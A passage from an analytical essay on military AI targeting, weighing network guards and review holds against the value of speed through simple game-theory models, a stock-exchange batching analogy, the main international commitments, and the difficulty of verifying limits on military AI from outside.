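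There is a good case for these programmes, partly on safety grounds. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was short of communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry found that the crew therefore lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace. A link to other radars and to a list of friendly flights might have saved the two airmen. A connection can also let a launcher fire at a missile that only a distant radar can detect.

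Most of these benefits come from sharing what sensors detect and what analysts know. The 2019 note and the Patriot crew both needed that kind of sharing. A force could connect its sensors and databases as widely as it likes and still put a guard on the one route from the analysis network to its offensive weapons. Defensive batteries could have their own direct links to radar, with no route from those links to offensive weapons.

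Once installed, a guard adds little delay. If it needs half a second per message, it would add less than three minutes a day in total for 340 strikes. Copying the same orders across an air gap at two minutes each would take more than 11 hours of work a day and bring back the typing errors. A guard is therefore usually better for strikes, although an air gap may still suit nuclear forces, which rarely need a new target quickly.

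These barriers cause more delay before the fighting than during it, because security officials have to approve each connection between networks of different secrecy, which can take months. A commander who wants to add a new type of drone this month has a good reason to ask the Barrier Removal Board for a waiver. Engineers could shorten the wait by getting one standard strike message approved in advance. Makers of new weapons would then build them to accept that message, and nobody would have to design and approve a new connection for each one.

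## Whether one side can slow down alone

A guard that delays each order by half a second gives an enemy very little, but a ten-minute hold on strikes against mobile launchers could let most of them escape. Opponents of separation argue that any such delay helps a rival who accepts none. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, want stricter limits on military AI but take this objection seriously. If Western forces commit to careful human review while China and Russia do not, they accept a disadvantage and get nothing in return. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk when the rival can't check it, because the rival then has no reason to change its own behaviour.

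### A game between two rivals

Suppose two rival forces, A and B, each choose between tight and loose coupling. If only one chooses tight coupling, it gains 3 points from its greater speed and the other loses 3. Each tightly coupled force also has more accidents, which take 1 point from both sides because a mistaken strike can start an escalation that hurts both. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

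| | B is loose | B is tight |
|---|---|---|
| A is loose | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A is tight | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B chooses loose coupling, A gets 2 from tight coupling and 0 from loose. If B chooses tight coupling, A gets −2 from tight and −4 from loose. A therefore does better with tight coupling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides choose tight coupling and get −2, although each would get 0 if both chose loose coupling.

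The result depends on two numbers. If *v* is the value of being faster and *c* is what a force's own accidents cost it, tight coupling pays when

*v* > *c*

A's choice does not depend on the harm its accidents do to B. Suppose A loses 4 points from its own accidents instead of 1. Tight coupling would then give A −1 if B is loosely coupled and −5 if B is tightly coupled, while loose coupling would still give A 0 and −4. A would therefore do better to slow down even if B never does. The same is true if A loses 1 point from accidents but gains only half a point from speed.

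A force can easily misjudge these numbers. It can measure its speed every day but may go years without a serious accident, so *c* is harder to estimate than *v*. The value of *c* also includes only the harms the force chooses to count. Küsters and Conradie point out that civilians killed by errors are not players in the game. A government that gives their deaths no weight will find tight coupling more attractive than one that does.

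In some rivalries the value of speed depends on what the other side does. Suppose a force gains only 1 point by being fast against a slow rival, loses 5 by being slow against a fast one, and loses 2 to its own accidents when it is fast. Each side would then stay loose if it were sure the other was loose, and tighten if it had serious doubts. Reliable evidence of restraint could end this race. In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence alone would not be enough, because each side would still gain by tightening against a loose rival.

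Rivals also face each other for years, so they can retaliate. With the payoffs in the table, a force that abandons mutual restraint gains 2 points a month until its rival responds, then loses 2 a month. If it gives equal weight to each of the next 24 months, it comes out ahead by cheating only if the rival takes more than a year to respond. *A Continuous Dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played prisoner's dilemmas lasting 60 seconds and could react at any moment. In most cases, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. The rate was less than half that when the researchers split the minute into eight rounds, and close to zero when people played only once.

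Fast reactions can therefore support restraint, but only if each side can see what the other is doing and has a future it wants to protect. A government that expects to lose a war this month may not care about the next 24 months.

### How often speed decides

The case for speed is strongest in air defence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes an argument that combat will come to require faster reactions than humans can manage, making the person in the process a liability. One of its examples is Phalanx, an automatic gun that is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Mobile launchers are the next clearest case. When two forces hunt each other's launchers, the one that finds and fires first destroys weapons that would otherwise have fired at it, so *v* is large for both.

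Much of the rest of a war is limited by things like aircraft and munitions rather than by how fast officers decide. Suppose software proposes 800 good targets a day, officers approve 400, and aircraft can strike 200. Doubling the number of proposals would add no strikes, and the officers could take twice as long over each target and still keep every aircraft busy. Munitions set a similar limit. A force with 3,000 long-range missiles that fires 300 a day runs out after ten days, and choosing targets twice as fast could only make it run out sooner. Firing the missiles sooner can still be an advantage if they destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy uses them.

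Speed also can't make up for bad intelligence, as the outdated record behind the Minab strike showed. Küsters and Conradie say that neither that strike nor the documented targeting errors in Gaza happened because there was too little time for review. Later reporting supports them on Minab, since the school was a fixed building on a list that staff had drawn up before the war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give a more general reason to doubt that speed decides wars. They distinguish prediction (filling in missing information) from judgement (deciding what matters and how much). AI makes prediction easier, which raises demand for judgement because somebody has to decide what to do with each prediction.

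How far a military can automate a task depends on how good the task's data is and how clear its goals are. Machines do well at logistics, which has plenty of data and clear goals. People keep the advantage in strategy, which has neither. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult goals, so they suit people working with machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay put targeting errors in the remaining group, where the goal is clear but the data is poor, so a machine can pursue the wrong thing very efficiently.

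*Prediction and Judgment* (2022) also predicts that a clever enemy will adapt. If software gets good at spotting launchers, the enemy can hide them in buses, build decoys or attack the alliance's political unity instead. Wars might then drag on with unclear results despite faster targeting. The paper expects friction inside military organisations and constant controversy.

When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote, language models could not yet draft plans or weigh one aim against another. Now that they can, prediction is harder to separate from judgement. Their point about the enemy still holds, because it does not depend on how good the model is. But it is more about how long wars last than who wins battles, and a force that loses its launchers on the first day may not survive long enough to benefit from a long war.

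Part of the US military agrees with them. The US Army War College's foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) attributes decision advantage to systems that expose uncertainty and encourage questions, not to "replacing military judgment with faster computation". This view is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's "speed wins", though it is an opinion about system design, not a measurement.

Speed can also affect whether a war starts. A side that expects to lose its missiles in the first few minutes has a reason to fire them first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses arms races, deterrence and escalation in a talk on autonomous weapons, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely, but they also thought that automation,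 used well, could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. Shanahan adds that a state could unsettle its rivals merely by appearing to automate its nuclear decisions.

### What an exchange can do that states cannot

Stock traders also compete on speed, and the IEX exchange tried to reduce that competition with a very short delay. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, so a lead of a few millionths of a second can win a trade at an out-of-date price. Trading firms therefore keep paying for faster equipment, even though they would all be better off if none of them did.

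Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, with everyone in the auction trading at the same price. Two traders who react to the same news will then usually land in the same batch, where the better price wins and not the faster computer. A trader with a lead of 100 microseconds benefits from it only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction. The chance of that is

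100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1%

In a submission to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would probably make markets less vulnerable to small flash crashes.

The design works because every order has to pass through the exchange, so no trader can opt out. But the big exchanges have not adopted it. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) attributes this to the income exchanges earn from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. These sales brought in an estimated $675 million to $790 million in the United States in 2015. In the paper's model, the first exchange to switch would win customers, but others would copy it and all of them would lose that income, so the existing exchanges don't switch. The economists think a regulator could order the change, or protect the first exchange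 to switch from imitators for a short period.

An army that slows down first may lose from the first day, whereas an exchange that switches first to trading at fixed intervals makes money until others copy it. If two armies could fire only on the hour, finding a target one minute sooner would matter only about one time in 60, when the hour fell within that minute. But nobody sets a firing schedule for both armies, and Küsters and Conradie note that no authority above states can compel them to comply.

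Distance can provide part of the delay, because a missile that takes half an hour to arrive gives both sides that long to think. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave American and Soviet leaders more time by eliminating their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, some of which could have reached their targets in about ten minutes. Inspectors could verify the elimination by watching crews destroy the missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over what it said were Russian violations.

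An alliance can also set common rules for its members, as an exchange does. Küsters and Conradie suggest that NATO require meaningful human control of any AI system that connects to joint operations. That would stop allies from undercutting one another, but it wouldn't bind Russia or China. A supplier's conditions are weaker still because the buyer can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude with models from other companies.

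### The promises so far

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", Saltini and Pan report. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022. Shanahan quotes their text, which covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. That would include an AI-generated attack warning, but the 2024 statement covers only the decision itself. The US Senate committee's proposed ban on AI in launch decisions would not cover such warnings either.

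The table lists the main commitments. None of them is legally binding.

| Commitment | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2022) | United States, United Kingdom, France | China, Russia |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | United States, China | Every other nuclear-armed state |
| American declaration on military AI (2023) | 58 states by November 2024 | China, Russia |
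| UN resolution 79/239 on military AI (2024) | 159 states voted for it | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| Declaration at the military AI summit in Spain (2026) | 35 of the 85 states present | United States, China |

The American declaration calls for training, testing and transparency. According to Shanahan, an early draft included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version doesn't mention them. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the UN resolution as acknowledging that the laws of war apply at every stage of a military AI system's life.

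The United States and China have become less willing to endorse the documents produced at international summits on military AI. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to endorse the one from the third, in Spain in February 2026. At the third summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted limits but did not want to hold themselves back against their adversaries.

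By late October 2026, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Mishra and colleagues count 129 countries that want a binding treaty, including China, and 12 that oppose one, including Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Such a treaty might not cover a system like Maven, in which a person approves each strike.

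China gives up little by supporting a treaty. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it defined the weapons it would ban as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon. China says military AI should be safe and under control, but AI is also central to its plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035.

Russia opposes a treaty and prefers to keep military AI out of new UN texts. In late November 2026, a UN committee passed a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and its drafters left out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected to the text. The General Assembly's AI resolutions of March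 and July 2024, led by the United States and China respectively, also left out military uses. Still, the vote shows that Russia can get a majority for AI rules that place no limits on its army.

### Checking software from outside

A hold is harder to verify than a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph, because a hold is just a number in a settings file. A country could show inspectors a ten-minute hold in the afternoon and set it to zero that night. Limits inside a model are even harder to check. Küsters and Conradie point out that two systems with the same chips and code can behave very differently, depending on how their developers trained them.

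Most of what separates advice from action is outside the model, in ordinary software and wiring that an inspector could understand. But few states would let a rival read their targeting software, because the rival could learn how to deceive it. A distant observer can see how quickly a force fires, but a fast strike may mean either that no person reviewed the target or that an officer approved it a week earlier. Game theorists call this pooling, because honest and dishonest states send the same signals and observers can't tell them apart.

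Küsters and Conradie propose four partial remedies. The last column adds to the weaknesses they acknowledge.

| Remedy | What outsiders could check | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how models behave in simulated crises | The test results | Test one model and field another |
| Restrict advanced chips | Imports, data centres, power use | Smuggle chips, or download models that others have trained |
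| Report errors that involve AI | Whether reports arrive | Say nothing |
| Add a standard set of limits that an international body audits | Whether the limits are there on the day | Switch them off afterwards |

The chip restrictions are the easiest to verify but the least relevant to how tightly AI is linked to weapons. Küsters and Conradie themselves say that Russia's military relies on open-weight models from other countries, so limiting its ability to train models would not slow it much. A small model can also be linked to a weapon as tightly as a large one.

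A useful precedent for the reporting scheme is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of dangerous encounters between their navies. Neither had to reveal how its ships worked, and both wanted to avoid a war that began with a collision. A similar agreement on AI could let a government quickly tell its rival that a strike was an error, before the rival responded to it as an attack, though the rival would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

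Signed approvals could make such a claim more credible. A force could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's approval log without publishing the log. After a disputed strike, it could show the log to an investigator, who could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the entries since the fingerprint was published. This would not reveal a strike that staff had never logged, or whether an officer had approved a strike without reviewing it.

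Saltini and Pan prefer their safety target partly because rules about methods are hard to verify, but the target is also hard to verify. If the true yearly risk of an accidental launch were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10 million, there would still be a 99 per cent chance of no accidental launch in ten years. Outsiders would have to trust each state's own calculation, and Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to make one with confidence.

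### Changes worth making alone

For many separations, *v* < *c*, because they slow the force very little and prevent accidents that would hurt it. Examples include validators, guards and links that can redirect a missile in flight. Separate credentials and fallback modes take some staff time, but they are more valuable against a hostile rival, which may try to hijack the model or jam the network.

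Even a commander who cares only about winning benefits from fewer mistakes. If 5 per cent of 3,000 missiles would hit the wrong targets, 150 would be wasted. Checks that caught 40 per cent of those errors would save 60 missiles for real targets. Küsters and Conradie add that a force which avoids such errors keeps more of its international support. They also argue that the duty to spare civilians still applies when an enemy ignores it, so a military can be obliged to keep some separations between AI advice and action even where they put it at a disadvantage.

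A unilateral hold is much harder to justify for strikes on mobile targets, because the delay gives a rival time to move them. The rival's cooperation would help most in these cases, but it is also hardest to get. A government would have to announce its hold to reassure the rival, but a rival that knows a force always waits ten minutes could avoid strikes by moving its launchers every nine minutes.

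Küsters and Conradie want European law to set a minimum review period for AI-generated targets. Publishing a single figure for all targets would show an enemy how much time it had to move the mobile ones. A government could instead publish the minimum for fixed sites only. An enemy can't move a bunker during the review, and a neighbour worried about a sudden strike on its command posts would learn how long the other side had promised to wait.
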